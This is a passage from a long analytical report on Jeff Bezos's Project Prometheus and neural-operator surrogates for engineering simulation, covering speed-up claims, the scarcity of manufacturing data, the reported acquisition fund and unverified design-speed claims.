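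A neural operator could in principle represent temperature, stress and velocity as separate channels of one field. Since each layer mixes the channels, the operator could learn how cooling affects the gap and predict the settled result in one pass. It would need training examples in which all these effects interact, and the simulations that produce them are among the most computationally demanding.

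"Unified multiphysics model" could mean such a network, or one trained on many separate problems, some about heat and others about stress or flow. 宇航猿 does not specify which Prometheus has built. The second kind could predict heat and stress well separately and still get the valve wrong, because it had never learned how the two affect each other.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

A surrogate costs a lot before its first useful prediction. Suppose its developers run $n$ training simulations that cost $C$ each, then spend $T$ on training, and each prediction afterwards costs $c$. Over $N$ uses the surrogate costs $nC + T + Nc$ in total, while simulating every case would cost $NC$. The surrogate becomes cheaper when

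$$N > \frac{nC+T}{C-c}$$

If a model needs 1,000 training simulations of 10 hours each and 500 hours of training, it takes 10,500 hours to build. Each prediction takes 0.01 hours (36 seconds) instead of 10 hours, which saves 9.99 hours, so the model breaks even after about 1,051 uses.

The speed of the predictions hardly affects this result. If each took a third of a second instead of 36 seconds, the break-even point would drop by only one use, to about 1,050. Nearly all of the computing goes into the training simulations, so as a rough rule, a surrogate has to make at least as many predictions as it had training examples before it saves any computing.

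Some engineering jobs need far fewer simulations than that. The language model agent that redesigned a stent, for instance, was limited to 15, so it would make no sense to run a thousand to train a model to replace them. A car company that tests thousands of body shapes for every new car would benefit much more. So would a manufacturer with an archive of old simulations, because it has already paid for the training data, which is most of the cost.

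The calculation also counts every hour equally, which understates the value of surrogates. Training simulations can run in parallel over a weekend, while an engineer is waiting for each prediction. Someone who gets an answer in 36 seconds will try ideas that would not have seemed worth a 10-hour wait. A company might reasonably pay for that even if the surrogate never saved as much computing time as it took to create.

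A general model would save more time by spreading its training over many products. If it could learn a new type of valve from 50 simulations and 25 hours of extra training, it would make up the time spent on that extra work after about 53 uses. This is the commercial case for what Prometheus is reportedly building, and it depends on how well a model can apply what it learned from one product to the next.

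### Faster than what?

Researchers have claimed very large speed-ups for years, but many of these claims were based on unfair comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79 percent) used a weak one for the comparison.

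McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair speed comparison. Both methods should be equally accurate or take equally long, and the conventional method should be an efficient one for the problem. Papers often broke the first condition by timing a surrogate against the highly precise simulation that had produced its training data, even though a rougher simulation would have matched the surrogate's accuracy. The choice of simulation can greatly change the reported speedup. Huang and Stuart's car simulation took 31 minutes when they stopped it early and 107 minutes when they didn't, so a surrogate's speedup would look about three and a half times larger if measured against the longer run.

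They then repeated ten of the published comparisons using stronger conventional methods, which won seven of them. The original Fourier neural operator was still faster, but by a factor of seven instead of 1,000. Another much-cited method went from 24 times faster to ten times slower. Unfavorable results also seemed to go unreported. Of 60 papers on a technique that its users know to be slower than standard methods, only seven mentioned how its efficiency compared.

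The review did not cover the mechanics of solids or the averaged-turbulence simulations that car makers use, both of which matter to a company like Prometheus. McGreivy and Hakim said they did not know whether research on solids had the same problem.

Huang and Stuart later answered part of the criticism by comparing neural operators with well-chosen conventional solvers at equal accuracy. The neural operators were still faster when moderate accuracy was enough. For a swirling two-dimensional flow much like one in the original Fourier paper, they were about ten times faster. That is close to the sevenfold advantage McGreivy and Hakim had found, though the hardware and networks were different. On the seepage problem, the neural operator was only slightly faster on an ordinary processor, but running it on a graphics chip, which is well suited to the large, regular calculations in neural networks,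 made it about ten times faster still.

Other careful tests have also found modest gains. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) compared its network with a conventional solver made coarse enough to be no more accurate. The network was about twice as fast for the spread of heat and four times as fast for advection, in which a flow carries a substance along. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) re-examined the original Fourier paper and found that the only speed-up it measured was about 440 times, not 1,000. That figure excluded the roughly 12 hours spent generating data and training.

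Huang and Stuart also left out that preparation time, deliberately, to test whether surrogates could outperform conventional solvers under the best conditions. At high accuracy, conventional solvers still did better in all three of their tests. A fairer comparison also raises the break-even point. If a rougher simulation that takes one hour is as accurate as the surrogate, but the training examples still took 10 hours each, the surrogate saves time overall only after about 10,600 uses instead of 1,051.

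However, their timings start after someone has prepared the input, so they probably leave out one of the surrogate's advantages. The conventional car simulation needs a mesh that fills the air around the car, while the neural operator needs only points on the car's surface. Since the setup often takes longer than the calculation, skipping part of it could save an engineer more time than a faster solver would.

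The larger speedups that researchers quote may still be meaningful for some purposes. Caltech reports that a neural operator is a million times faster than standard simulations at predicting when the plasma in a fusion reactor will become unstable. That number might be smaller if the methods were compared at equal accuracy. But the people running a reactor need the warning in time to prevent the instability, so even an accurate simulation is no use to them if it is too slow.

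### Shapes outside the training set

The car test shows how a surrogate performs on a shape that an engineer might design. Huang and Stuart trained the neural operator on 4,000 cars from a public collection of 8,000, then used it to predict the pressure on cars outside the training set. With about 40,000 points on each surface, the average error was 12 percent. Their detailed simulation had about the same error after 2,000 rounds, although they measured the two errors against different reference solutions.

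A 12 percent error is acceptable for throwing out bad shapes early in a project. Later, the versions an engineer compares may differ by only a percent or two. The surrogate might still rank them correctly if it makes similar mistakes on each, but the engineer would have to check that with a full simulation.

Some errors were much larger than the average. The largest was on a fairly tall car with strong pressure changes over its hood. This is a problem because designers use simulation most when they are trying something unusual. An optimization program could make the problem worse, because it looks for the shape with the best predicted score and may find one where the prediction is wrong.

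All of those cars came from the same collection. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) instead tested five surrogates trained on one set of cars on four other sets, which differed in shape, simulation software, turbulence model and flow conditions. Surrogates of this kind cannot predict a new class of vehicle accurately without further training, so the researchers trained them on a limited number of new simulations, a process called fine-tuning.

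Fine-tuning a general model beat training a surrogate from scratch in fewer than half of the comparisons, although the general model had already learned something about airflow and should have saved money at this stage. Fine-tuning also made the surrogates less accurate on the cars they had learned first. Nerrise and colleagues reduced this forgetting with a method called Georeplay, which also trains the surrogate on old simulations that resemble the new ones, but only when both would move its parameters in the same direction. Georeplay lowered the error on the original cars in 77 of 80 settings and was as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on the new ones.

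*CarBench* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It trains surrogates on some car body types, tests them on others, such as fastbacks, and finds that they can extrapolate between types. That is probably an easier test, since all the cars belong to one benchmark. A valve also differs from a car far more than one car body type differs from another.

Weather forecasting is the field's clearest success, but it may be a special case. FourCastNet, a neural operator model from Anandkumar's team, competes with the best physics-based forecasts, according to Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*. The Earth's shape stays the same from day to day, so past weather is good training data for predicting future weather. Engineers deliberately change the shapes of the things they design, so past simulations may be a less reliable guide to new designs.

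Huang and Stuart recommend combining neural operators with conventional solvers. A neural operator could supply the first guess and a solver could finish the calculation, or the neural operator could estimate its own uncertainty and the solver could be used for doubtful cases. Such a system would be slower than a neural operator alone, but engineers would probably require at least this safeguard for a part that must not burst.

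### Accelerated Understanding's model

Anandkumar and Jenik are betting that models struggle with unfamiliar shapes because they are trained on too little physics. Their company, Accelerated Understanding, has built a single neural operator for many kinds of physical systems. According to AsiaOne, it can take in and produce so much information that a single computer might not be able to handle it. Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026) reports that it processed five trillion pieces of data in one prompt in tests.

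This model takes a physical field as its prompt instead of a sentence. A grid with 1,000 points in each of the three spatial dimensions, followed over 1,000 moments in time, has a trillion points. If each point has a pressure, a temperature and three numbers for velocity, the prompt contains five trillion numbers. The company may count differently, but this gives an idea of the scale.

Language models could not read such a prompt with standard attention, which compares every piece of the input with every other. A trillion pieces would require about a trillion trillion comparisons, and Anandkumar told Latent Space that "all of the world's compute will not be enough." The work in a Fourier transform grows much more slowly with input size, reaching roughly 40 trillion steps per channel for the same input, ignoring a constant factor.

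The five trillion figure measures how large a field the model can take in, and a model can still predict a field it has room for badly. Many engineering problems are also far smaller. For example, Huang and Stuart's detailed car simulation had 22 million cells and no time dimension. The capacity would help most with objects that combine tiny details and large distances, such as a chip whose transistors heat the whole package.

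Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, a machine-generated summary of a podcast with the two founders, gives the model's size as up to a trillion parameters and describes custom software that splits a single training example across many machines. Engineers can run the model at low resolution for early ideas and save the huge inputs for the hardest problems. The summary is a weaker source than an interview transcript or a paper.

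The summary also describes a way to train with fewer solved examples, by checking the network's predictions against the laws of physics. If a network predicts temperatures of −130, −100 and −30 for the three-cell valve wall, the middle one must be wrong, because it should equal the average of its neighbors, which is −80. The training program can measure such violations at every point and add them to the loss without running a simulation. This gives the network far more feedback than a language model gets from a person's rating of a whole answer, and may let the network become more accurate than the simulations it learned from.

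Researchers have had mixed results using physical laws to train neural networks. McGreivy and Hakim note that physics-informed neural networks, which train a new network to satisfy the equations of each problem, are orders of magnitude slower than standard solvers and often fail to reach a reasonable answer. Accelerated Understanding trains one network for many problems, so it does not have to restart training for each one. The method also requires the network to predict everything in the equations. A surrogate that predicts only the pressure on a car's surface, like Huang and Stuart's, gives the training program too little to check.

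For Prometheus, the most relevant claim in the summary is that one larger model trained on several areas of physics did better than separate models of the same size for each area. If that holds up, it is a good argument for a unified multiphysics model. But it is hard to reconcile with Nerrise and colleagues' results, in which what surrogates learned from one set of cars often helped little with another. Scale and variety may explain the difference, since their surrogates had started from a single set of cars. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025) reports on other models trained on physics data, so Accelerated Understanding is not the only one taking this approach.

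Anandkumar's best real-world evidence is a medical catheter. Bacteria can travel up a catheter against the flow, and her team wanted to hinder them with small triangular shapes on the inside. The researchers simulated different designs with a neural operator and 3D printed only one, at the end. Bacterial contamination fell a hundredfold, she told Business Standard. The model only had to lead the team to a shape that worked, even if it got some details of the flow wrong.

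That was one device and one main kind of physics. Accelerated Understanding is starting its commercial work with semiconductors and energy, and Anandkumar says it is already designing new kinds of chips with manufacturers she declined to name. Bezos's Prometheus is also aiming at chips, so the two companies may compete for customers.

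## Training data and the plan to buy manufacturers

Companies that built language models could start with the huge amount of text already on the internet. Bezos and Bajaj acknowledged to Axios in June 2026 that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" for Prometheus to learn from. Researchers share some engineering data, such as the collection of 8,000 cars that Huang and Stuart used, but it consists largely of simulations of a few kinds of object. It rarely records how someone made a part or what went wrong.

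### Cracks on an X-ray

In November, Bezos used precision casting as an example to explain the shortage, according to 宇航猿. People have poured metal into molds for thousands of years, yet foundries still rely heavily on experienced workers to look for cracks on industrial X-rays or CT scans. When the workers find a crack, they add insulation to particular parts of the mold, pour again and check the new casting.

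Insulation helps because metal shrinks as it solidifies. If a thin section solidifies early, it can cut off the liquid metal that a thicker section behind it still needs, which leaves a cavity or a crack. Insulating the thin section keeps it liquid for longer. Someone who has cast similar parts for 20 years may guess where to put the insulation on the second attempt, and has little reason to write down why.

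To learn this skill, a model would need examples that connect the part's shape, the alloy, the temperatures and the position of the insulation with the X-ray of the casting, including failures, which show what causes cracks. But a foundry usually keeps only the recipe that finally worked and melts down the bad castings. 宇航猿 adds that many traditional factories don't have even basic digital monitoring equipment, so nobody could recover the temperatures afterwards. Unlike text, which people write for others to read, these records are extra work for a foundry, whose business is selling castings.

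Manufacturers with good data protect it, because a competitor with a leaked recipe could skip years of failed castings. According to 宇航猿's Chinese account, Bezos told the November audience that companies with unique data should not share it and should guard against leaks. This advice is odd coming from someone whose company needs such data, but it is sensible and may reassure customers.

### What physics can supply

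Prometheus makes most of its training data itself, Bajaj told Hoffman, who reported that the rest includes test results and data from collaborations with manufacturers. In November, Bajaj said the company's own multiphysics simulation system generates synthetic data, or training data produced by computation. 宇航猿 reports that this greatly reduces the need for manufacturers' sensitive data, and that Prometheus can train its base model without their core proprietary processes.

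Synthetic data has some advantages over data from physical tests. A simulation gives the temperature and stress at every point inside a valve, while a physical test may have only a handful of sensors on the surface. Engineers can also burst a simulated valve 10,000 times, changing one dimension at a time, without hurting anyone. But Bezos told CNBC that creating the data was "a very expensive investment" and one reason the company had to raise so much money.

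The more serious problem, as with any surrogate, is that a model trained only on a simulator's output inherits its errors. If $p$ is the model's prediction, $s$ the simulator's answer and $r$ the real value, then

$$|p-r|\le|p-s|+|s-r|$$

More synthetic data can reduce the first term on the right, the difference between the model and the simulator, but not the second. Suppose a simulator calculates that one section of a casting solidifies in 40 seconds, but it takes 46 because the worker coated the mold more thickly than the instructions specify. A model trained on a million simulated castings could learn to predict exactly 40 seconds and still be off by six.

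Tolerances cause a similar problem. Some valves control flow with a rod that slides inside a close-fitting sleeve. Suppose the drawing specifies a gap of 0.02 millimeters, but the gaps in the finished valves range from 0.01 to 0.03. Leakage through a gap this narrow grows roughly with the cube of its width, so the loosest valve leaks about 27 times as much as the tightest. A simulation based on the drawing gives a single leak rate, and the loosest valve leaks more than three times that much.

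Engineers can simulate this variation by running the calculation with many different gaps. They can add a crack or a worn edge in the same way, if they know how large it is and where it tends to appear. But they have to measure real parts to get those numbers, so simulation reduces the data shortage without eliminating it.

It is also unclear whether Prometheus generates its data with a conventional solver or a learned model. If it uses a learned model, that model's errors would enter the training data.

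### A robot arm and its simulated copy

*FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand industrial machines, also measures the gap between simulated and real data. The researchers took recordings of a UR3, a small robot arm, picking up and placing objects. They had a simulated UR3 follow the same joint commands with the same payloads, and compared 1,155 pairs of runs.

The joint angles differed by 3.65 degrees and the gripper's position by about 13 millimeters, on an average that gives large errors extra weight. The simulated motors also drew noticeably different currents from the real ones. An error of 13 millimeters may not matter when a robot drops boxes into a bin, but it would prevent the robot from pushing a pin into a hole.

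The gripper's orientation was much further off, with a median error of 2,605 milliradians, or about 149 degrees. Errors of three or four degrees in each of the arm's six joints could turn the gripper by little more than 20 degrees, so the rest probably comes from a mismatch in how the two systems record orientation. The smaller errors are better evidence of a physical gap, though tuning the simulator's standard UR3 to match this particular arm might close some of it.

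The test involved no casting, and the size of its errors is a poor guide to how wrong Prometheus's simulations are. But the movement of a few rigid links is one of the easier things to simulate. In casting, liquid metal flows, freezes, shrinks and sometimes cracks, so simulations of it probably need at least as much checking against real parts.

*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes a robot that has trouble opening a drawer. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation from the robot's logs and a scan. The simulated robot approaches the drawer in the same way but opens it easily, so the simulation is missing whatever caused the real failure. After retraining the robot, the engineers have to test it on other real drawers, including some at different sites, to find out whether the fix works beyond the original one. A scan of a valve could mislead its designers in the same way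 if it recorded the shape but missed the friction or a flaw inside the metal.

The review also covers ways to judge a simulator by whether it ranks options in the right order. One penalizes a wrong order according to how much the options differ in reality. If three valve designs survive 9,000, 8,900 and 4,000 cycles in real tests, swapping the first two brings a penalty of 100, while ranking the worst design above the best brings one of 5,000. This suits engineers choosing between designs, who mainly need the ranking to be right.

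A few real tests can also correct many simulated ones. If 10,000 simulated valves leak 4 milliliters a minute on average, and 20 real ones leak an average of 0.5 more than their own simulations predicted, then 4.5 is a better estimate of the real average. This gets more information from each physical test, but 20 valves will probably not include the one in 500 with a hidden crack.

### Tests, experiments and partners

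The test results that Prometheus has obtained from manufacturers can therefore be far more useful than their number suggests. A test of a real valve includes the effect of every pore in the metal and every worn cutting tool, even those nobody knew about. But the results often reveal little about why a part failed. A record may state that a valve began to leak after 30,000 cycles without identifying what wore out. Manufacturers also tend to build and test designs they already expect to work, so their results would include few of the bad ideas a model has to learn to avoid. Bezos and Bajaj declined to tell Hoffman which companies supplied the results.

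Prometheus could fill some of these gaps by paying for its own experiments. Bezos told CNBC that the company has to create data sets and get access to ones that are "very hard to access", but neither founder has explained how much of the created data comes from measurement rather than simulation. A company that ran a foundry just for data could do things that make no commercial sense, such as deliberately misplacing insulation and X-raying every bad casting. It would still have trouble reproducing an old furnace with a door that no longer seals, or the wear on a valve after ten years in a chemical plant.

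Partners can provide that context, and their engineers can explain why they made each change. Bezos told Hoffman that some of the data "comes from collaboration with companies that are improving their processes". Blue Origin, which has tried the tools on two projects, is an obvious candidate, though he did not name it as a source. Outside partners will probably hold back whatever gives them an advantage over competitors. Prometheus may be able to train a base model without those secrets, but they often include how a foundry solved its hardest problems.

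The founders have given slightly different impressions of how well their data protects them from competitors. When Faber suggested that it gave Prometheus a "moat", a lasting advantage that rivals cannot easily copy, Bezos called it "very differentiated". When Hoffman asked, in an article published the same day, whether the data from collaborations was proprietary, he replied that "the last thing I'm worried about is moats." The level of protection should depend on the kind of data. Any rival with enough compute can generate examples from the laws of physics, and Accelerated Understanding is already training on physics. Rivals cannot generate the X-rays that a foundry has on file, which is one argument for buying the foundry.

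### The $100 billion fund

The *Financial Times* reported on February 26, 2026, that Prometheus was trying to raise "tens of billions of dollars" to buy businesses disrupted by AI and use the technology to improve their profit margins. PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus Seeks Billions to Reinvent Industrial Giants With AI* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Wilkins, in *Jeff Bezos Gathering Money to Buy Companies Gutted by AI*, adds that a new holding company would make the purchases. The fundraising talks had included JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund.

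Three weeks later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the target was $100 billion. To Vima's *Jeff Bezos in Talks to Raise $100 Billion for AI Manufacturing Fund* carries the *Journal*'s article, which cites investor documents and people familiar with the effort. The documents called the fund a "manufacturing transformation vehicle" that would buy companies in sectors such as chipmaking, defense and aerospace. Bezos had traveled to the Middle East to discuss it with sovereign wealth funds, then to Singapore, and was meeting some of the world's largest asset managers. His spokesperson did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026).

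JPMorgan was also in preliminary talks, through an initiative for which it had launched a $10 billion fund. The *Journal* wrote that the bank might back "the project", which could mean the acquisition fund or Prometheus itself. JPMorgan invested in Prometheus in June, but that does not show that it also committed money to buying factories.

The two newspapers' descriptions of the targets are somewhat inconsistent. A business that AI has disrupted may be cheap, while a successful chipmaker or defense contractor is likely to be expensive. The fund could buy both kinds, or the plan may have changed between the reports. Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026) listed other basic questions that its sources had not answered, including whether Prometheus would own the fund or only sell tools to its companies, perhaps exclusively. It also questioned the fund's size. SoftBank's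 Vision Fund was the only private fund that had raised close to $100 billion, and it had relied heavily on Middle Eastern governments that might now be more careful with their money.

Axios reported in June that the acquired companies would feed data into Prometheus, and presumed that they would get AI tools in return. The *Journal*'s article covers Bezos's plan to use the technology to make the companies more efficient and profitable, but doesn't mention the data. Investment firms were already trying something similar in accounting and property management, though those are service businesses, not manufacturers.

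In a foundry, the exchange might begin with temperature sensors on the molds and a rule that workers scan every cracked casting before scrapping it. Workers would mark each crack and record where they had put the insulation. A model trained on these records could then suggest where to put it on the next part, and each new X-ray would show whether the suggestion was right. Collecting enough examples would take time, because a foundry that pours 50,000 castings a year and scraps 4 percent produces only 2,000 failures, spread over many different parts and causes.

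### What Bezos has confirmed

Bezos and Bajaj declined to discuss the fund with Axios or Hoffman in June. When Faber raised it in the CNBC interview, Bezos said "we may buy parts of companies" that could benefit from the technology and then help them improve their manufacturing. He said the plan was "still in work". Faber compared it with private equity, in which a firm buys companies, increases their value and usually sells them later. Bezos replied that he was not sure he would frame it that way, but did not offer another description.

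By November Bezos was talking about investments more than takeovers. According to 宇航猿, he told the Semafor audience that manufacturing is a market worth tens of trillions of dollars, and that Prometheus could not be a "walled garden" and had to work with thousands of outside companies. It would also invest in some of the traditional companies that use its tools and share in their gains.

This may be a retreat from the plan the newspapers described, perhaps because the money was hard to raise. It may also be a gentler way to describe the same plan in front of potential customers. Bezos has not publicly confirmed or withdrawn the $100 billion target.

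As of early December 2026, neither Bezos nor Prometheus had confirmed buying any manufacturer. Prometheus's one known acquisition, General Agents, was an AI startup. Faisal (2026) noted in *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO* on November 22 that Prometheus had not announced any customers either.

### Owning the factory or selling to it

Sacra makes the best case for ownership. Conservative manufacturers often refuse to give an AI company access to their data or let it change how they work, but an owner can insist on both. Sacra's analysts also expect an owner to keep all of the improvement in profits instead of sharing it with a customer. They compare the plan with Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, which buys businesses to hold for decades. A long holding period would suit the casting companies they list among the possible targets, since a foundry might need years to build up useful records.

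The financial case for buying manufacturers is less clear. Suppose a factory has annual costs of $900 million and a profit of $100 million, and a buyer pays ten times that profit, $1 billion. If the tools cut costs by 5 percent, profit rises by $45 million and the buyer's annual return goes from 10 percent to 14.5 percent, most of which comes from profit the factory was already making. A software supplier that charged a fifth of the savings would get only $9 million, but it would not have to tie up $1 billion.

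If everyone expected the tools to work, the factory's owners could ask for ten times the improved profit, or $1.45 billion, and the buyer's return would fall back to 10 percent. So the fund would do best to buy early, while sellers still doubted the technology, but its investors would then take the risk that the tools might not work.

Owning manufacturers could also deter customers. An independent valve maker, for example, would have to give Prometheus its requirements and drawings even if a sister company of Prometheus sold competing valves. Amazon, which Bezos founded, has a similar conflict because it sells its own goods alongside those of independent merchants. In 2022 it promised the European Commission that it would not use merchants' private sales data to compete with them. Prometheus could make a similar promise or let customers run the tools on their own computers, but it has announced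 neither.

This objection is serious because $100 billion would buy 100 manufacturers at $1 billion each, while Bezos wants to work with thousands. If owning those 100 made even a fraction of the others unwilling to share data, Prometheus could end up with less data than before.

Running factories is also a different business from developing AI. A foundry manager has to find workers for the night shift, buy metal, keep people safe and deliver on time, and may not welcome a model's suggestion to try moving the insulation. The owner can order the trial but also bears the cost of a late delivery. Bezos has some manufacturing experience through his rocket company, Blue Origin, whose chief executive, Dave Limp, has joined Prometheus's board, according to the *Journal*. But Blue Origin is a single manufacturer that Bezos has funded with billions of dollars a year of his own money, and he could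 hardly fund a hundred manufacturers that way.

American export controls restrict who may see technical data about weapons and many aerospace parts, so Prometheus might not be allowed to combine the records of two defense or aerospace companies even if the same fund owned both. Money from foreign governments could also lead to security reviews of the purchases.

Wilkins objects that the plan could give one person control of too much industry. He compares Bezos with the banker J. P. Morgan, who bought struggling railroads, steel companies and other manufacturers, and combined 67 percent of American steel production in one company, US Steel. The comparison is weak for now, because US Steel dominated its industry and Bezos has not confirmed buying any manufacturers. It would be stronger if the fund bought many suppliers of one critical product, such as castings for jet engines, and gave the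 best tools only to them.

Minority stakes, which Bezos seemed to favor in November, cost less than full takeovers, leave the managers in charge and may worry competitors less. But a minority shareholder usually cannot order a foundry to install sensors or hand over its X-rays, so Prometheus would have to negotiate for the data as part of each investment.

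## What Prometheus has demonstrated

Prometheus has not released a product, given a date for one, or published a paper or benchmark result. When 宇航猿 looked at the company's website in November 2026, it showed little more than a logo. Outsiders know about the tools' performance only from Bezos and Bajaj, mostly from two conversations five months apart, and from press accounts of a few internal tests.

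### From faster simulations to finished designs

In June, Faber asked Bezos what signs of progress justified raising so much capital. Bezos said that on "certain benchmarks" the company could run "some of these simulations" much faster than traditional techniques, according to CNBC's transcript (2026). He gave no figure and did not mention accuracy, so the claim is plausible but not very informative. He also said Prometheus was at "the very early stages".

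He made a much bolder claim at the Semafor conference in November, saying the tools could design analog chips, radios and valves in 12 hours, work that would normally take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. The two published accounts differ slightly. Tiarsmith writes that the tools "designed" analog chips and radios in that time, which means they have done it at least once. 宇航猿, who also mentions valves, describes a general ability to finish such designs.

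Analog chips work with continuously varying voltages, such as the faint signal from a phone's antenna, while digital chips represent signals as ones and zeros. Engineers still do much of the analog work by hand, because neighboring wires interfere with each other and tiny differences between transistors can keep the circuit from working properly. It would be a considerable achievement if the tools could do this work reliably.

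The June and November claims are consistent. Design proceeds in rounds, since an engineer has to see how one version performed before improving it. If each simulation took 107 minutes, like Huang and Stuart's most detailed car calculation, 12 hours would allow six rounds, while simulations of 36 seconds would allow 1,200. Extra computers allow testing more versions per round but don't allow more rounds. So a system that finishes in 12 hours probably depends on very fast simulations, unless it does little checking.

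### What the 12 hours leave out

If the tools take 12 hours to produce a design that takes a team of engineers six to nine months, they cut the elapsed time by a factor of about 365 to 550. Some of that reduction comes from computers working at night. At 160 working hours a month, each engineer on the team would spend 960 to 1,440 hours on the design, which is 80 to 120 times as long as the tools need.

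The labor is a separate matter. Ten people working for six months put in 60 engineer-months, and 20 people working for nine months put in 180, so the conventional design takes between 5 and 15 years of one person's work. Bezos did not say how much human work remains when the tools do the job. There must be some, because someone has to write the specification and look at the result. If people spend a time $b$ on the job before the run and $a$ after it, and the run itself takes $r$, then a project that used to take $T$ is faster by a factor of

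$$\frac{T}{b+r+a}$$

If two engineers spent a week preparing the request and two weeks checking and correcting the design, the whole job would take three weeks and 12 hours instead of six months, and the speedup would drop from 365 times to about 8.5. Reducing the run to one minute would raise it only to 8.7. The two engineers would together do about 1.4 engineer-months of work, at least 43 times less than the original team. In this example the tools save far more labor than time, although Bezos talks mainly about speed. In June he told Axios that the whole dream-build loop might become ten times faster or more, which was also a more modest aim than the November figure.

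The source of the six-to-nine-month figure is unclear. It could be the length of a real project or an estimate of what a typical team would need. The 12 hours cannot include making the chip, because a chip factory takes weeks or months to make a batch, but the six to nine months may include making a first batch and measuring it in a laboratory. If so, Bezos was comparing the time for design alone with the time for design, manufacturing and testing.

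The specification matters just as much. An amplifier that differs slightly from a well-known one is far easier than a new radio with a strict power limit. It is also odd that a chip, a radio and a valve would all take 12 hours, since they have so little in common. The figure may be a rough upper limit, or the run time the company allows, rather than a measurement of each job.

The running time also doesn't determine the cost. A 12-hour run could use one computer or 10,000 graphics chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the larger run would cost $360,000. The engineers would cost between $1.2 million and $3.6 million if each cost the company $20,000 a month. So even the larger run could be good value, but if it succeeded only on the fourth attempt, Prometheus would have spent $1.44 million, more than the smaller team would cost.

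### How often the designs work

Neither account of the November talk mentions a finished chip, radio or valve that anyone had measured. An analog circuit that works well in simulation can still fail when it is built, and 宇航猿 warns that a model's mistake could force a manufacturer to scrap an entire batch.

The tools could be useful even with a high failure rate. If only one run in ten produces a working design, and simulation reliably exposes the faulty ones, engineers would need about ten runs, or five days, to get a design that works, which is still 36 times faster than six months. But if the faults appear only in the finished chip, and each batch takes three months, trying ten designs one after another would take two and a half years. Engineers can shorten this by putting several designs on the same silicon wafer. Ten designs would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one that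 works.

So the tools' ability to recognize their own bad designs may matter more than how often they produce them. In Gao and colleagues' tests, general AI agents were weak at recognizing their own bad designs.

A few successes would not show that Prometheus's tools are reliable. If Prometheus had built one chip, one radio and one valve, and all three worked, the tools could still have a failure rate of 63 percent, because at that rate three successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. If 20 designs out of 20 worked, the failure rate could, by the same reasoning, still be as high as 14 percent. A complete list of attempts, including failures, would therefore be better evidence than one impressive example.

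A convincing trial could start with an outside company writing a specification that Prometheus had never seen. Prometheus would run its tools and record every hour people spent on the job, while a conventional team worked to the same specification with the best software it could buy. An independent laboratory would then measure both teams' parts. By Bezos's estimate, the conventional team would need less than a year for the design, and Prometheus can afford the experiment.

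### Radio parts that researchers built

Other groups have designed radio hardware by computer, then built and measured it. In 2022 Zheng Liu, Emir Ali Karahan and Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University described an amplifier chip for very high radio frequencies, with metal structures they had designed using deep learning. Their method treats the metal as a grid of small squares, each filled or empty, whereas a human designer would usually start from a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions.

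Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares allows about $10^{77}$ patterns, far too many to simulate. The researchers therefore trained a surrogate model on electromagnetic simulations and used it in a search program to look for patterns that suited the amplifier. The finished chip could deliver at least half its peak power at every frequency from 30 to 94 gigahertz, an unusually wide range.

Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that the approach produces designs in minutes. This makes a 12-hour radio more plausible, because AI had already made one difficult part of the work that fast. But the Princeton network designed only the metal structures that guide the signal, and its users were specialists who knew what to ask for. Sengupta has also cautioned that people still have to correct some of the designs.

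An older NASA project gives a better idea of the labor involved. In 2006, NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. This kind of algorithm makes many random variations of a design, keeps the best, varies those and repeats. The antennas, which looked like bent paper clips, worked in space.

Gregory Hornby and colleagues, who developed the antennas, reported that the first prototype took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for a conventional antenna for the same mission. The computer searched for the design, but people still had to define the problem, make the antenna and measure it, so the labor fell by only about 40 percent. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, which changed the requirements, the team adjusted the program and had two new prototypes within a month. Prometheus's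 tools could save time in the same way if most of the preparation for one valve or radio can be reused for the next.

### A Mars helicopter from one prompt

In the internal test with the most published detail, a Prometheus engineer who had worked on the Mars helicopter at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave the system a one-sentence prompt to redesign the aircraft. According to 宇航猿, the system compared a craft with four rotors, a helicopter with two stacked rotors turning in opposite directions, and a fixed-wing airplane. It chose the stacked rotors, in an arrangement very similar to NASA's, and calculated details such as the blades' chord (their width from front to back).

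NASA's helicopter, Ingenuity, weighed 1.8 kilograms and flew 72 times in air roughly 100 times thinner than Earth's. Its blades turned about 2,400 times a minute, nearly five times as fast as the main rotor of an ordinary passenger helicopter, according to Space Daily's *NASA’s 1.8-kilogram Ingenuity helicopter flew through Martian air roughly 100 times thinner* (2026). The reason for the high speed is in the formula for lift:

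$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^2\,S\,C$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed of the blades through it, $S$ their total area, and $C$ a number that depends on their shape and angle. The speed $v$ varies along each blade, but a typical value is good enough for a comparison. Mars has 38 percent of Earth's gravity, so the craft needs less lift, but the air is 100 times thinner. To hover there, it needs $v^2S$ to be about 38 times as large as on Earth.

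Speed alone can't supply all of that lift, because the same blades would have to move about six times as fast. Sound travels at only about 240 meters per second in the cold Martian air, and drag rises sharply as the blade tips approach that speed. Ingenuity's rotors were 1.2 meters across, so at 2,400 turns a minute their tips were already moving at 150 meters per second. A designer therefore has to get much of the lift from larger blades, and calculating the right chord is a real engineering problem.

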